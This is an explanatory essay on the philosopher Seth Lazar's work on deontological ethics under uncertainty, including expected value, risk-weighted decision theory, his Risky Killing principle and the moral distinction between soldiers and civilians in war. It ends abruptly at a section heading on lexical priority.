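# Seth Lazar on risk, duty and uncertainty, and what his work offers AI ethics

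## Duties when the facts are uncertain

Seth Lazar is a political philosopher who moved from the ethics of war to artificial intelligence through a long project on how people who believe in duties should act when they are unsure of the facts. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he wrote his Oxford doctorate, "War and Associative Duties", under the philosopher Henry Shue. His first book, *Sparing Civilians*, argues that killing civilians in war is worse than killing soldiers. Several philosophers had begun to attack that view, and in *A Man of Many Mentors*, a profile in the Australian National University (ANU) student newspaper Woroni, he worried that their arguments would "be read by individuals who will then go kill people". The profile also describes a second book he was planning, *Duty Under Doubt*. His CV lists no such book, and he instead published the ideas in a series of papers from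 2015 onwards. In 2018 he began leading a research programme on machine intelligence at ANU. He is now a professor at Johns Hopkins University and directs the MINT Lab, a research group on AI and liberal democracy.

Moral philosophers often argue from cases in which everyone knows what will happen, but people making real choices rarely do. One example in Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* (2020) is a firefighter considering a hazard-reduction burn, a small, deliberate fire that clears away fuel before a large fire can reach it. Many of Australia's fiercest bushfires started as burns of this kind, when the weather changed unexpectedly. The firefighter has to decide in the morning whether she may light the fire, without knowing what the wind will do in the afternoon.

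Consequentialism is the view that an act is permissible if and only if no available act has a better outcome, so a consequentialist can start on the firefighter's decision by considering the possible outcomes and their odds. Lazar is a deontologist, which means he thinks duties and rights can forbid the act with the best outcome and permit an act with a worse one. On this view, it is wrong to kill one innocent person to harvest organs for five others, even though more people would live. Someone who holds the last ticket to a play may also keep it, even if a friend would enjoy the evening somewhat more. Deontologists also tend to think that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help, and they distrust arguments that place a heavy burden on a few people to give small benefits to many. Lazar complains that deontologists have no systematic account of what these duties require when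 nobody knows whether an act will hurt anyone.

He distinguishes whether the burn is objectively permissible from whether it is subjectively permissible. Objective permissibility depends on all the facts that bear on the act. If a hot wind is going to blow towards the town in the afternoon, lighting the fire that morning is objectively wrong, whatever anyone believes. Subjective permissibility depends on the firefighter's imperfect information. If nothing that morning suggests the wind will change, lighting the fire may still be subjectively permissible, but it probably isn't if a reliable forecast predicts the change.

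"Imperfect information" could mean what she believes or what her evidence supports, which differ if she misreads the forecast. Lazar stays neutral for most of the paper, but towards the end he leans towards a stricter standard, based on the probabilities she would have had after doing the research she was morally required to do. He admits that this may be circular, since someone must first work out how much research was required.

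Lazar is looking for a criterion of subjective permissibility, meaning conditions that an act meets if and only if it is subjectively permissible, and that explain why it is. This differs from a decision procedure, which is a set of steps that a crew could follow on the fire ground. Some critics think philosophers should be writing procedures. Lazar sees the need, but thinks it hubris for philosophers to claim more than a small role, because good procedures depend on experience and practical wisdom, which philosophers are not known for. He is also sceptical of having one principle for helping under risk and another for harming, because a person who doesn't know whether her act will help or harm, as in the case of the burn, doesn't know which principle to use.

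The firefighter is uncertain about the weather, but she could also be uncertain about which moral theory is true. In *Morality Under Risk*, a doctoral thesis that Lazar co-supervised, Lee-Stronach (2018) distinguishes empirical uncertainty, which concerns an act's kind or consequences given a fixed moral theory, from moral uncertainty, which concerns the theory itself. The main problem particular to moral uncertainty is how to compare the size of a wrong on one theory with the size of a wrong on another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains at length. Lazar's work on risk is mainly about empirical uncertainty, though the two kinds are not always easy to separate. One of his examples is eating animals that might turn out to have moral status, a question that no forecast will settle.

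### What the burn is worth

The standard answer in decision theory, the study of rational choice with imperfect information, is that the firefighter should choose the act with the highest expected value. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, a successful burn is worth 10, a disaster −1,000 and doing nothing 0. If the chance of disaster is 2%, the burn scores (0.98 × 10) + (0.02 × −1,000) = −10.2, and she should leave the scrub alone. At 0.5% it scores +4.95, and she should light it. Burning has the higher expected value only when the chance of disaster is below about 0.99%. Lazar, like most decision theorists, calls the value of an outcome its "utility". Utility in this sense measures how strongly reasons support an outcome, and a person can use it without being a utilitarian.

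She cannot simply do whatever is most likely to be objectively right, because at a 2% risk the burn has a 98% chance of turning out to be the better choice and is still reckless. The philosopher Frank Jackson gives a sharper case, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A doctor can treat a minor skin complaint with drug A, which will very likely relieve it without fully curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. She ought to prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best of the three.

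So a criterion of subjective permissibility must account for both how bad and how likely the bad outcomes are. In *Deontological Decision Theory and the Grounds of Subjective Permissibility*, Lazar (2019) distinguishes two things one might discount by probability: verdicts about which acts are objectively permissible, and the reasons behind those verdicts. *Duty and Doubt* discounts the reasons.

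### Two defences that Lazar rejects

Lazar first asks why deontologists would want to use expected value, and then whether they can. The most common defence is that someone who always picks the option with the higher expected value will tend to end up with more value over many choices. For example, if 1,000 burns each carry a 0.5% risk of disaster, on average 995 succeed and five end in disaster, for a total of +4,950. Lazar rejects this defence. On a deontological view, a good long-run total does not make it permissible to wrong someone today, and people who may choose less than the best in single cases have no duty to produce the best total. *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum 2017) also rejects the defence, and adds an objection that does not depend on deontology. Occasional exceptions hardly change the long-run total, so it is unclear what the argument implies for any one choice.

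Decision theorists usually prefer to defend expected value by appeal to the axioms of rational preference. They prove a representation theorem, which shows that if a person's preferences among gambles obey certain rules of consistency, then there is some assignment of probabilities and values on which that person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. The defence therefore depends on how plausible the rules are. One of them is transitivity, which says that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

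Lazar objects, first, that this gives no guidance. If the numbers only summarize the firefighter's preferences, they cannot help her form a preference about the burn. They can at most expose an inconsistency, and a moral monster's preferences can be perfectly consistent. He also objects that deontologists have reason to break the rules. In a case he borrows from the philosopher Frances Kamm, a man may play golf rather than save a drowning child at high risk to himself, and he may save the child at that risk rather than keep an appointment. But he may not play golf rather than keep the appointment. These permissions are not transitive, so no single scale of value, combined with a rule to choose the highest-ranked option, will reproduce what he may do.

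Lazar also objects that the axioms require every pair of options to be comparable. This objection fits badly with the rest of his paper, because he defends comparability next. His case against the axioms therefore has to rest on Kamm's golfer example.

### Ranking

The rule that one must always choose the maximum falls with the two defences, but Lazar finds two other theses in decision theory that a deontologist can accept. He calls them Ranking and Linear Discounting.

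Ranking is the claim that the reasons for and against an act are comparable, at least within one dimension of moral strength. Either one reason outweighs the other, or they are equal or roughly equal. This rules out incomparability, where none of those relations holds. Ranking does not require exact measurement, and it allows considerations to amplify each other or cancel out rather than simply add up. It also allows more than one dimension of strength, which Lazar needs for COST, his own rule for permissible choice.

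His argument against incomparability uses the example of a national park. Parliament is about to open the park to resource extraction, and the only way to stop the vote is to set off an explosive that will kill an innocent person. Suppose that the park's natural beauty (N) and the wrong of killing (K) are incomparable. Most people would still want to say that saving the park outweighs some low probability of killing, say 1%. As that probability rises, it reaches a point p at which the two sides are roughly equal. A killing that is certain weighs at least as much as a killing with probability p, so K weighs at least roughly as much as N, which makes the two comparable.

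Anyone who holds that N and K are incomparable must therefore say that not even the smallest risk of K can be weighed against N. Many choices carry some small chance of involving incomparable considerations, and on this view that chance is enough to make the options incomparable. Lazar borrows a word from the philosopher William MacAskill and calls incomparability "infectious" for this reason. He takes the paralysis that would follow as a refutation of the view.

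The weak step is the gradual increase in probability. It assumes that N and the risk of K balance somewhere between 1% and certainty, and a defender of incomparability can deny that. N might clearly outweigh a 1% chance of K, but as the probability rises, the two might become incomparable without ever balancing, so that neither outweighs the other and they are not even roughly equal. Tiny risks would stay comparable, and the incomparability would not spread to them. The argument works against people who think incomparable things remain so at every probability, but not against this more modest view. Lee-Stronach, for one, adopts expected value while leaving room for some considerations that cannot be compared.

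A newer argument gives Ranking better support. In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) start from two principles about gambles. The first is that one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The second is that one gamble is better overall than another if it gives some people an unambiguously better prospect and everyone else an equally good one. They show that, with modest further assumptions, these principles rule out many forms of incomparability. Their argument is about moral and prudential value, while Lazar writes about reasons, so it does not fit his discussion perfectly.

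### Linear Discounting

Linear Discounting is the thesis that a reason counts in direct proportion to the probability that it applies, so a 2% chance of disaster gets 2% of the weight of a certain disaster. The philosophers Graham Oddie and Peter Milne thought this obvious. They asked why an extra 0.01 of probability should matter more when it raises an outcome's probability from 0.1 to 0.11 than from 0.9 to 0.91. Lazar accepts the thesis but calls this defence of it table-thumping. He thinks the thesis is surprisingly hard to justify, and offers two arguments for it.

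Some philosophers would let people ignore very small probabilities, treat very high ones as certainty, or give special weight to crossing the 50:50 line. Such thresholds give no stable answer unless one way of dividing up the possibilities is privileged. Suppose a firefighter planning a controlled burn may ignore any possibility below 1%. There is a 2% chance that the weather turns, so she calls off the burn. But if she divides that chance into a shift of wind to the west (0.7%), a shift to the north (0.7%) and a jump in temperature (0.6%), she may ignore all three and light the fire, even though the weather is no safer.

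His other argument is more general and harder to assess. Expected value multiplies a probability by a value, so any product reached by adjusting the probability can also be reached by adjusting the value. No verdict about a case can therefore refute Linear Discounting by itself. The choice between the two adjustments depends on which better explains the verdict. Lazar says that probabilities reflect evidence and values reflect practical reasons, so an adjustment made for a practical reason belongs in the values. His example is the Risky Killing principle, on which killing an innocent person is objectively worse the more likely the act was to kill them. The principle is motivated by respect for the victim, which is a practical reason, so Lazar adjusts the badness of the killing and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

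He adds that probability affects different duties in different ways. Somewhere, a phone call could save a person who will otherwise die in the next five minutes, but someone with no idea whom to call has no duty to make it. In Lazar's view, though, someone who kills by accident, with no way of knowing, has still breached a duty to the victim, even if the killer may be fully excused. Applying the same probability discount to every duty would miss this difference.

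Tenenbaum thinks deontologists should not multiply an act's wrongness by its probability. If lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect, he argues, nothing in a deontological theory implies that a 10% chance of lying expresses a tenth of the disrespect. On his account, risk changes what kind of act a person performs. Seriously endangering a bystander to stop an attacker is wrong, but imposing a trivial risk on her is a different kind of act, and permissible. The boundary between the two kinds is vague, and a tiny drop in risk is never enough by itself to make a wrong act permissible.

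Tenenbaum also describes a case that is awkward for expected value theory. Three people are drowning in the bay to the left and three in the bay to the right. A rescuer in a boat can reach only one group, with a 97% chance of arriving in time on the left and 98% on the right. Tenenbaum finds it permissible to flip a coin and give each group a fair chance. But going right has the higher expected value, because it saves 2.94 lives on average and going left saves 2.91. One could call the two options roughly equal, as Ranking allows. Tenenbaum replies that flipping a coin seems just as permissible with twenty people in each bay, where the gap grows to 0.2 of a life, and that anyone who defends a theory that counts lives has to explain why that gap still does not matter.

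These objections show that Linear Discounting does not follow from deontology, but Lazar claims only that the two are compatible and that proportional weight is the natural place to start. Tenenbaum's cases weaken that claim but do not refute it. A firefighter still has to combine the stakes with the odds somehow, and "seriously endangering" gives her little guidance when the risk is 1%.

### Buchak's alternative

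The rival theory that Lazar takes most seriously comes from Lara Buchak, a philosopher who worked with him on a research grant about ethics and risk. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) summarises her theory, in which rational choice depends on values, probabilities and the agent's attitude to risk.

Her example is a choice of jobs. A dull, stable job is worth 4 for certain. A start-up has a 20% chance of failing (worth 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Its expected value is 4.01, so it narrowly wins. Buchak reaches the same figure by another route. The start-up guarantees at least 1, with an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least a further 2, and a 1% chance of 1 more on top. Then she lets each person weight those chances with a function r, which runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and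 never falls:

Risk-weighted value = worst value + r(chance of doing better) × (gain) + r(chance of doing better still) × (further gain), and so on.

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. Someone cautious might have r(p) = p², which reduces the weight of any gain that is not guaranteed. For that person the start-up is worth 1 + (0.64 × 3) + (0.09 × 2) + (0.0001 × 1) = 3.10, so the stable job, still worth 4, is clearly better. In this theory, cautious people care more about how things go if they go badly, but they don't misjudge the odds and may value every outcome just as a bolder person does.

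For the burn, the worst value is −1,000 and success is a gain of 1,010. The cautious firefighter gets different answers from the same invented numbers:

| Chance of disaster | Expected value | Risk-weighted value, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −10.2 | −30.0 |
| 0.5% | +4.95 | −0.07 |
| 0.1% | +8.99 | +7.98 |

At 0.5% she narrowly decides against a fire that expected value favours.

Lazar's argument about thresholds does not obviously apply to Buchak's theory. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, sets the theory out by merging outcomes of equal value before ordering them, so splitting "the weather turns" into several equally bad possibilities changes nothing. Against Buchak, Lazar relies on the point about where adjustments belong. Her function r is the same for a given person in every choice, whereas he thinks that how risk matters depends on what is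 at stake and which duty applies. If the discount has to vary with the content of the outcomes, it is simpler to vary their values instead.

To match the cautious firefighter's −0.07 with plain expected value, one has to set the disaster at about −2,005 instead of −1,000. To match her −30.0 at a 2% risk, one has to set it at about −1,990. The value of the same burned town therefore has to depend on how likely it was to burn. Lazar can accept this, since the Risky Killing principle already makes the badness of a killing depend on its probability. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard expected value theory does not allow it. And if values can change with probabilities, Linear Discounting rules out very little, and becomes closer to a bookkeeping rule than a claim about how much risks matter. Buchak argues in her book that her theory is not just expected value with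 more elaborate outcomes.

Lazar partly concedes this point. Later in the paper he says that whether attitudes to risk go into the values, the probabilities or some third factor is basically a modelling choice, and that the harder question is which attitude a person ought to have. Suppose a villain offers a choice between flipping a coin and rolling a die. If the coin lands heads, he kills both Alf and Betty, and if it lands tails, he kills nobody. If the die comes up even, he kills Alf, and if it comes up odd, he kills Betty. With either option, the average number of deaths is one. A cautious person would roll the die because at most one person can die, while a bolder person would flip the coin because it is the only option that might save both.

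Buchak thinks that when a choice affects other people, one should defer to the most cautious of them, within reason. Lazar is not sure, and suspects that the right degree of caution also rises with how bad the worst case is. For a firefighter upwind of a town, that could be enough reason not to light a fire at a risk of 0.5%.

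## Why a riskier killing is a worse wrong

Suppose the firefighter lights the burn and it kills someone. The risk she took plainly affects how much blame she deserves and whether lighting the fire was subjectively permissible. In *Risky Killing* (2017), Lazar argues, contrary to what most philosophers would say, that it also affects how badly, in light of all the facts, she wronged the person who died. According to his Risky Killing principle, an act that kills an innocent person is objectively worse, other things equal, the more likely it was, when the agent acted, to kill an innocent person.

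"Innocent" here means not liable to be killed, whatever the person's character. A person is liable if they have lost the protection of the right to life, for example because they are responsible for an unjustified threat and killing them is a necessary and proportionate way to stop it. "Worse" means a graver pro tanto wrong. A pro tanto wrong is an act with a weighty moral reason against it, which other reasons may outweigh. The principle therefore ranks killings by how much they wrong the victim, but doesn't determine whether any of them is permissible.

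Lazar's main example is Allie, a demolition worker who is about to destroy a building so that developers can use the site. In one version, a check has found nobody, there is no noise or movement, and the probability that someone is inside is 0.01. In a second version, Allie hears a voice calling, which could be a television, and the probability is 0.8. In both versions she goes ahead and kills Bruce, who is stuck inside through no fault of his own. Lazar thinks she wrongs him more seriously in the second. Other philosophers had mostly asked whether it is wrong to impose a risk that comes to nothing. Lazar asks whether the reasons against taking a risk still count once the harm occurs, and he answers that they do, in addition to the reason not to kill.

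### Disrespect and security

His first argument is that the riskier killing shows more disrespect. Allie is sure to profit from the demolition. If she goes ahead when the probability of an innocent death is 0.8, she values avoiding that death at no more than 1.25 times the profit (1 ÷ 0.8), which is a gross insult to Bruce. At a probability of 0.01, the upper limit is 100 times the profit, which may still be too low but is much less insulting. Regretting the death doesn't remove the disrespect, because Allie's indifference to Bruce's standing is disrespectful enough.

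These figures are only upper limits. If Allie acts at 0.01 but would have been just as willing to act at 0.8, her real attitude to Bruce is the same in both versions. Lazar replies that this is a fact about her character, and that Bruce's complaint covers only what her act committed her to. Lazar compares her to a drunk racist who goes looking for a fight and assaults a man for reasons unrelated to race. The victim may be dismayed to learn about the racism, but it is not part of what was wrong with that assault.

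The second argument is about security. It uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people have some goods only if they would keep them in a range of other circumstances. A friend who would leave if the money ran out, for example, is not really a friend. Lazar thinks that, in the same way, people are secure only if their escape from wrongful harm does not depend on luck. He values this security partly because depending on luck takes away control over one's life, and partly because being an object of other people's concern is good in itself. When Allie acts at 0.8, she shows that she is ready to act whenever the probability is 0.8 or less. That covers many more situations than those where it is 0.01 or less, so Bruce would have needed much better luck to be safe from her.

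Most people already accept that riskier conduct is worse when nobody gets hurt. Driving through a housing estate at 150 miles an hour is worse than driving through it at 60, even if the road is empty. Lazar claims that the complaint about the risk remains when the driver hits someone. If Allie had exposed a second man, Charlie, to the same risk and he had miraculously survived, both men could complain about their lost security, but only Bruce could complain about his lost life. This makes the loss of security look like a second wrong alongside the killing, rather than something that makes the killing itself worse. Either way, the risk makes what Allie did to Bruce worse overall.

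### Whose probabilities count

Bruce is in the building in both versions, so the objective chance of killing him cannot explain the difference between them. Lazar instead uses Allie's own degrees of belief, because both arguments infer something about her from what she chose to do, and evidence that never affected her beliefs cannot support such an inference. Her beliefs must be sincere, so she gains nothing by talking herself into a low estimate of the risk while knowing better. They must also be sane, which rules out believing that fire and explosions cannot hurt people.

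The killer's beliefs about the risk do not have to be reasonable. Suppose Allie hears what any normal person would recognise as a human cry, but sincerely takes it for a bushbaby, a small primate with a similar scream, although she is in central London and nowhere near the zoo. Lazar calls this very stupid, but he still uses her low probability, so she wrongs Bruce less than a worker who recognised the cry and carried on. His book could have avoided this uncomfortable result. Benbaji (2018), in *The Lesser Evil Dilemma for Sparing Civilians*, quotes a version of the principle that starts from the killer's evidence and does not treat the wrong as less serious when a mistaken belief results from negligence. That is closer to the stricter standard Lazar later leaned towards for subjective permissibility.

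### The sniper

The principle also covers doubt about whether the person who dies is innocent, as well as doubt about whether anyone will die. In another of Lazar's cases, a sniper is firing into a rally near the demolition site. Allie hears on her radio that the shots are coming from her building, and through a telescope she sees a man who seems to be aiming a rifle. She is 99% sure that he is the sniper, so she blows up the building. The man is Bruce, who was holding a camera with a long lens. In a variant, she has no telescope and no report of where the shots are coming from, and she is only 20% sure. The probability that her target is innocent is 0.01 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, and Lazar again thinks the second killing is worse.

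Lazar thinks the wrong grows roughly in proportion to the probability that the act will kill, but at an increasing rate as the probability that the victim is innocent rises. He is unsure what to say if Bruce really is the sniper and Allie shoots on a mere guess. Bruce then has no right to life, so her disrespect cannot aggravate a violation of it, though he might still complain that she took avoidable risks with his security. Lazar leaves such cases out of the principle.

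The principle affects what people may do, because someone deciding whether to kill has to know how bad a mistake would be. *In dubious battle* (Lazar 2018) considers two ways to make such decisions. One is to apply a threshold, like the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but Lazar thinks this approach faces insurmountable obstacles. The other is to include the wrongs and rights of a deontological theory in an expected value calculation.

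*Risky Killing* contains a worked example of the second approach. An agent can achieve the same goal by killing either B or C, either of whom may be liable. Killing an innocent person scores −100 if the agent was certain that the person was innocent and −50 if the agent was certain that the person was liable. The score varies in a straight line between the two, which Lazar chooses for simplicity, although he thinks the true curve is steeper at the top. Killing someone who is liable scores 0. C is 50% likely to be liable, so killing him if he is innocent scores −75, and the expected value of killing him is 0.5 × −75 = −37.5. B is only 10% likely to be liable, so killing him if he is innocent scores −95, and the expected value is 0.9 × −95 = −85.5. Without the principle, every killing of an innocent person would score −100.

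| Target | Chance of innocence | With the principle | Without it | Net value of a goal worth 40, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 | −37.5 | −50 | +2.5 / −10 |
| B | 0.9 | −85.5 | −90 | −45.5 / −50 |

C is the better target whether or not the principle holds, but a goal worth 40 justifies killing him only if it does. Under the principle, the probability q that the target is innocent counts twice, because the expected disvalue of the killing is q × (50 + 50q).

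But the result depends on where the scale is fixed. The principle implies only that riskier killings are worse than less risky ones, and Lazar chooses numbers that make the less risky ones less bad rather than making the riskier ones worse. If the scale ran from −100 to −200 instead, killing C would score 0.5 × −150 = −75, and the principle would make the act harder to justify. Lazar's choice makes sense if our firmest judgements about how bad it is to kill come from cases where the killer knows the victim is innocent.

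### Blame, intention and justified killing

Lazar rejects the objection that risk affects only how much Allie is to blame, because the loss of security is something Bruce suffers. He also gives cases to show that being to blame is different from wronging someone. If somebody secretly gives Allie a drug that makes her reckless, and she goes ahead at 0.8, she may be blameless, yet she treats Bruce with the same disrespect. If she goes ahead at 0.8 and nobody was ever going to be in the building, she is to blame but has wronged nobody. If a critic replies that blameworthiness gives people a reason to avoid an act, Lazar thinks the dispute is only about words.

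A better version of the objection brings in a third party. In the book review *Seth Lazar, Sparing Civilians*, Parry (2020) imagines two attackers who each threaten to break the same innocent person's leg, mistakenly believing that the victim is about to harm many people. On one attacker's evidence, the victim is 80% likely to be liable, and on the other's, only 20%. A bystander who knows all this can stop only one of them. The principle implies that she should stop the second, because that attacker would commit the graver wrong. Parry finds this hard to believe, since the victim ends up with a broken leg either way. Lazar could reply that the extra wrong gives reasons only to the attacker. But his book claims that killing civilians is worse from everyone's point of view, and Parry points out that this reply would leave outsiders with less reason to use the law to protect civilians. If the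 extra wrong were only a matter of blame, it would be easy to explain why the bystander could be indifferent about which attacker to stop.

Another doubt concerns intentional killing. Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher, denied that the number of bullets matters when someone plays Russian roulette with another person's life and the victim dies. Lazar replies that, with a 1,000-chamber gun, it is surely worse to load 999 chambers than to load one. He suggests that people miss the difference in ordinary cases because the intention to kill for no reason is so bad that they notice nothing else.

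In *The Moral Distinction Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, Tadros (2018) sides with Parfit and offers an explanation. A man who drives home to watch the football can point out that he would probably not hit anyone, and if the risk is small enough, this justifies the drive. A murderer cannot say in his own defence that he might have missed, because he was trying not to miss. Courts do not give a sniper a lighter sentence for being a poor shot. The exception is people who do not want to succeed, such as someone whose boss threatens to harm him unless he tries his hardest to kill.

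Lazar's gun example does not settle this, because a person who loads 999 chambers also seems more determined to kill than a person who loads one. A sniper who does his best from a long way off is equally determined whatever the odds, and Tadros's verdict is more convincing in that case. But his argument does not affect the case of Allie, the sniper at the rally. She does not intend to kill an innocent person, so the chance that her target is liable can still count in her favour. Tadros therefore proposes that the gravity of an intentional killing depends on the risk that the victim was not liable, while the gravity of an unintended killing depends on the risk that the act would kill innocent people. Lazar's argument about war depends only on the claim about intentional killing.

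Justified killings are a harder case for Lazar. Suppose the building is about to collapse onto a school full of children, so that Allie could permissibly demolish it even if she knew Bruce was inside. She may not be disrespecting Bruce by going ahead. Lazar says the disrespect remains but other reasons outweigh it, and that even if it disappears when a killing is justified, it still raises how much good the killing must achieve to be justified. He argues that killing one person as a side effect of saving one other is wrong partly because of the disrespect, and that saving five may be enough to overcome it.

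Lazar's own measure of disrespect suggests otherwise. If the demolition saves forty children, going ahead with a 0.8 probability of killing Bruce implies only that avoiding his death is worth at most 1.25 times as much as saving all forty, which disrespects no one. The security argument is stronger here, because Bruce's safety still depends on luck, however good Allie's reasons are.

### Soldiers and civilians

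In *Sparing Civilians* (2015), Lazar answered philosophers who had come to regard the special protection of civilians as at best a useful fiction. Much of the challenge to that protection came from Jeff McMahan, who argues that people become liable to attack in war by being responsible for unjust threats. Civilians can share this responsibility by voting, paying taxes and working in war industries. Frowe (2018), in *Symposium on Seth Lazar's Sparing Civilians*, explains the resulting dilemma. If a little responsibility is enough for liability, many civilians are legitimate targets. If liability requires a lot of responsibility, many soldiers are not liable either, and even a just war involves intentionally killing many innocent people.

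Lazar sets the bar high. In *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (2017), he denies, for example, that British and American voters and taxpayers were liable because of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which he considers unjust. To avoid pacifism, he then has to show that killing innocent soldiers is less bad than killing innocent civilians. In a paper on risk and the ethics of war, Lazar (2015) argues as follows:

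1. Killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, when the killer acted, that the victim was innocent.
2. In war, killing innocent civilians is almost always riskier, in this sense, than killing innocent soldiers.
3. So killing innocent civilians is worse than killing innocent soldiers.
4. Almost all civilians in war are innocent.
5. Killing innocent civilians is worse than killing liable soldiers.
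6. So killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers.

The second premise is empirical. Benbaji illustrates it with a civilian who is 25% likely to be liable and a soldier who is 50% likely, but these figures are not measurements. The fourth premise is partly empirical too, since it depends both on how much civilians contribute to wars and on how much contribution makes a person liable.

Tadros accepts the second premise for soldiers who fight on the just side, but thinks it often fails for their enemies. Allied soldiers in the Second World War were no more liable than Allied civilians, so he doubts that it was less wrong for German soldiers to kill them. He thinks it was often worse, since killing Allied soldiers prolonged Nazi rule and thwarted people who were risking their lives to end it. Lazar, who wants his conclusion to apply to both sides, can reply that the premise is about what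 the killer believes, and a German soldier may sincerely have thought Allied soldiers likelier to be liable. But then the protection of civilians depends on what their attackers believe. Lazar excludes beliefs that rest on rejecting basic moral principles, so killing enemy civilians is no less wrong for a fanatic who denies that they have rights. It might still be less wrong for a soldier who is badly mistaken about what those civilians have done.

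The argument from risk is one of five in the book, and according to Frowe, Lazar does not present any of them as decisive by itself. Another is that killing civilians usually achieves nothing. Lazar gives this limited weight, and in the Examining Ethics podcast interview *Should Civilians Be Spared with Seth Lazar* (2016), he called the idea that killing civilians is irrational "wishful thinking", since suicide attacks can be militarily effective. He also argues that killers tend to use civilians as tools, for example to terrorise a government, whereas they kill soldiers mainly to remove a threat. The other two arguments are that civilians are more vulnerable and less able to defend themselves, and that soldiers weaken their own protection by acting recklessly or by accepting danger to draw fire away from civilians.

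### Benbaji's large numbers

Benbaji doubts that the argument from risk can protect civilians when the numbers are large. Suppose a bomber can save 1,000 innocent people either by killing 400 civilians, each 25% likely to be liable, or by killing 600 soldiers, each 50% likely to be liable. About 300 innocent people will die either way. If the relevant risk is that the act will kill someone innocent, the two attacks are equally risky, and attacking the civilians kills fewer people. Benbaji therefore thinks Lazar must mean the risk that each particular victim is innocent, which is 75% for a civilian and 50% for a soldier. In *Risky Killing*, though, Lazar leans towards counting the risk that the act will kill someone innocent, while admitting that he has no settled view. If Bruce is one of ten people who are equally likely to be the one person in a building, the chance that Allie will kill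 Bruce is only 0.08, but Lazar thinks this lower chance doesn't make the wrong to Bruce any less serious.

The individual reading also has a problem. Suppose someone must kill either four soldiers, three of whom are liable, or two civilians, one of whom is liable. One innocent person dies either way. Each soldier is only 25% likely to be innocent and each civilian 50%, so the individual reading favours killing four people instead of two. Benbaji concludes that numbers must matter more than risk, and that Lazar faces a dilemma. Lazar can accept that saving 1,000 people justifies killing the 400 civilians as well as the 600 soldiers, or he can deny that it justifies killing either group, which leads back to pacifism.

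Lazar's reply depends on how fast the wrong grows as the probability rises. He says in *Risky Killing* that his 2018 response to the symposium, *Strengthening moral distinction*, argues at length for the steeper curve. The scale from the example of B and C gives a rough idea of how much this helps. On the straight line, the 300 innocent civilians score −87.5 each, or −26,250 in total, and the 300 innocent soldiers −75 each, or −22,500. A goal worth between 22,500 and 26,250 would therefore justify killing the soldiers but not the civilians, which avoids both sides of Benbaji's dilemma. If the wrong rises with the square of the probability instead, the range is somewhat wider, from 18,750 to about 23,440.

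These sums give no weight to the deaths of liable people, and attacking the soldiers would kill 200 more of them. On the straight line, if each of those deaths scored worse than −18.75, attacking the civilians would be the better option. Any goal above the range would also justify attacking the civilians if that were the only way to achieve it. Benbaji wants a rule like the one in international law, which forbids the attack almost regardless of the numbers, and no curve with a finite top can supply that. Lazar does not want the right to life to have absolute weight, but he thinks it will very rarely be permissible to kill known innocents on purpose.

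## Absolute priorities and small probabilities

Saving enough other lives may outweigh one person's right to life. But if someone can either save one person's life or spare a crowd a mild, short headache each, many philosophers think she should save the life, however large the crowd. On this view, saving a life has absolute priority over preventing headaches, or "lexical priority", a term from the political philosopher John Rawls.

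That claim concerns choices whose outcomes are known. But driving to the pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend carries a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian. If lives have absolute priority over headaches, it is unclear how to treat a tiny chance of losing a life.

### The challenge to absolute priority

In 2006 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued that absolutist theories cannot deal with risk. Lee-Stronach sets out the three rules they considered. The first forbids any act that has some chance of doing what the theory prohibits. Almost every act has some such chance, so this rule forbids nearly everything, including the drive. The second forbids only acts that are certain to do what the theory prohibits, and since almost nothing is certain, it hardly ever applies. The third forbids acts whose risk of doing what the theory prohibits exceeds a set limit, such as 5%.

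A limit leads to inconsistent verdicts when acts combine. Suppose a doctor has two patients, and each needs a drug with a 4% chance of causing serious harm. Each treatment is within the limit, so she may treat either patient. But if the risks are independent, the chance of harming at least one is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is over the limit, so she may not treat both.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) extends the argument to every theory that gives one thing absolute priority over another. For example, Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Huemer replies that if even the smallest chance of a masterpiece took priority, all charitable money should go to training artists and none to people whose lives are barely worth living.

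Someone could avoid the inconsistency by applying the limit to a whole series of acts, so that treating the first patient makes it wrong to treat the second. Huemer objects with an example from criminal trials. Suppose the limit on the risk of punishing an innocent person is 5%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is 0.005%. After 1,026 such convictions, the chance that at least one defendant was innocent passes 5%, and the courts would have to stop convicting people. If jurors counted only their own past verdicts, the standard of proof would depend on who happened to be on the jury.

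Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch instead defend a limit on the risk to each individual. Neither patient faces more than a 4% risk, so on their view the doctor may treat both. Huemer objects to this kind of view by imagining a soldier in a just war who follows a 10% limit. The soldier can end the war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%, so the limit lets him destroy a city but not shoot the brother.

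Huemer solves the problem by giving up absolute priority, so that every reason has a finite weight and Linear Discounting can handle risk without a limit. Lazar also accepts Linear Discounting, so he must explain how to combine it with the judgement about lives and headaches.

### A ceiling on headaches

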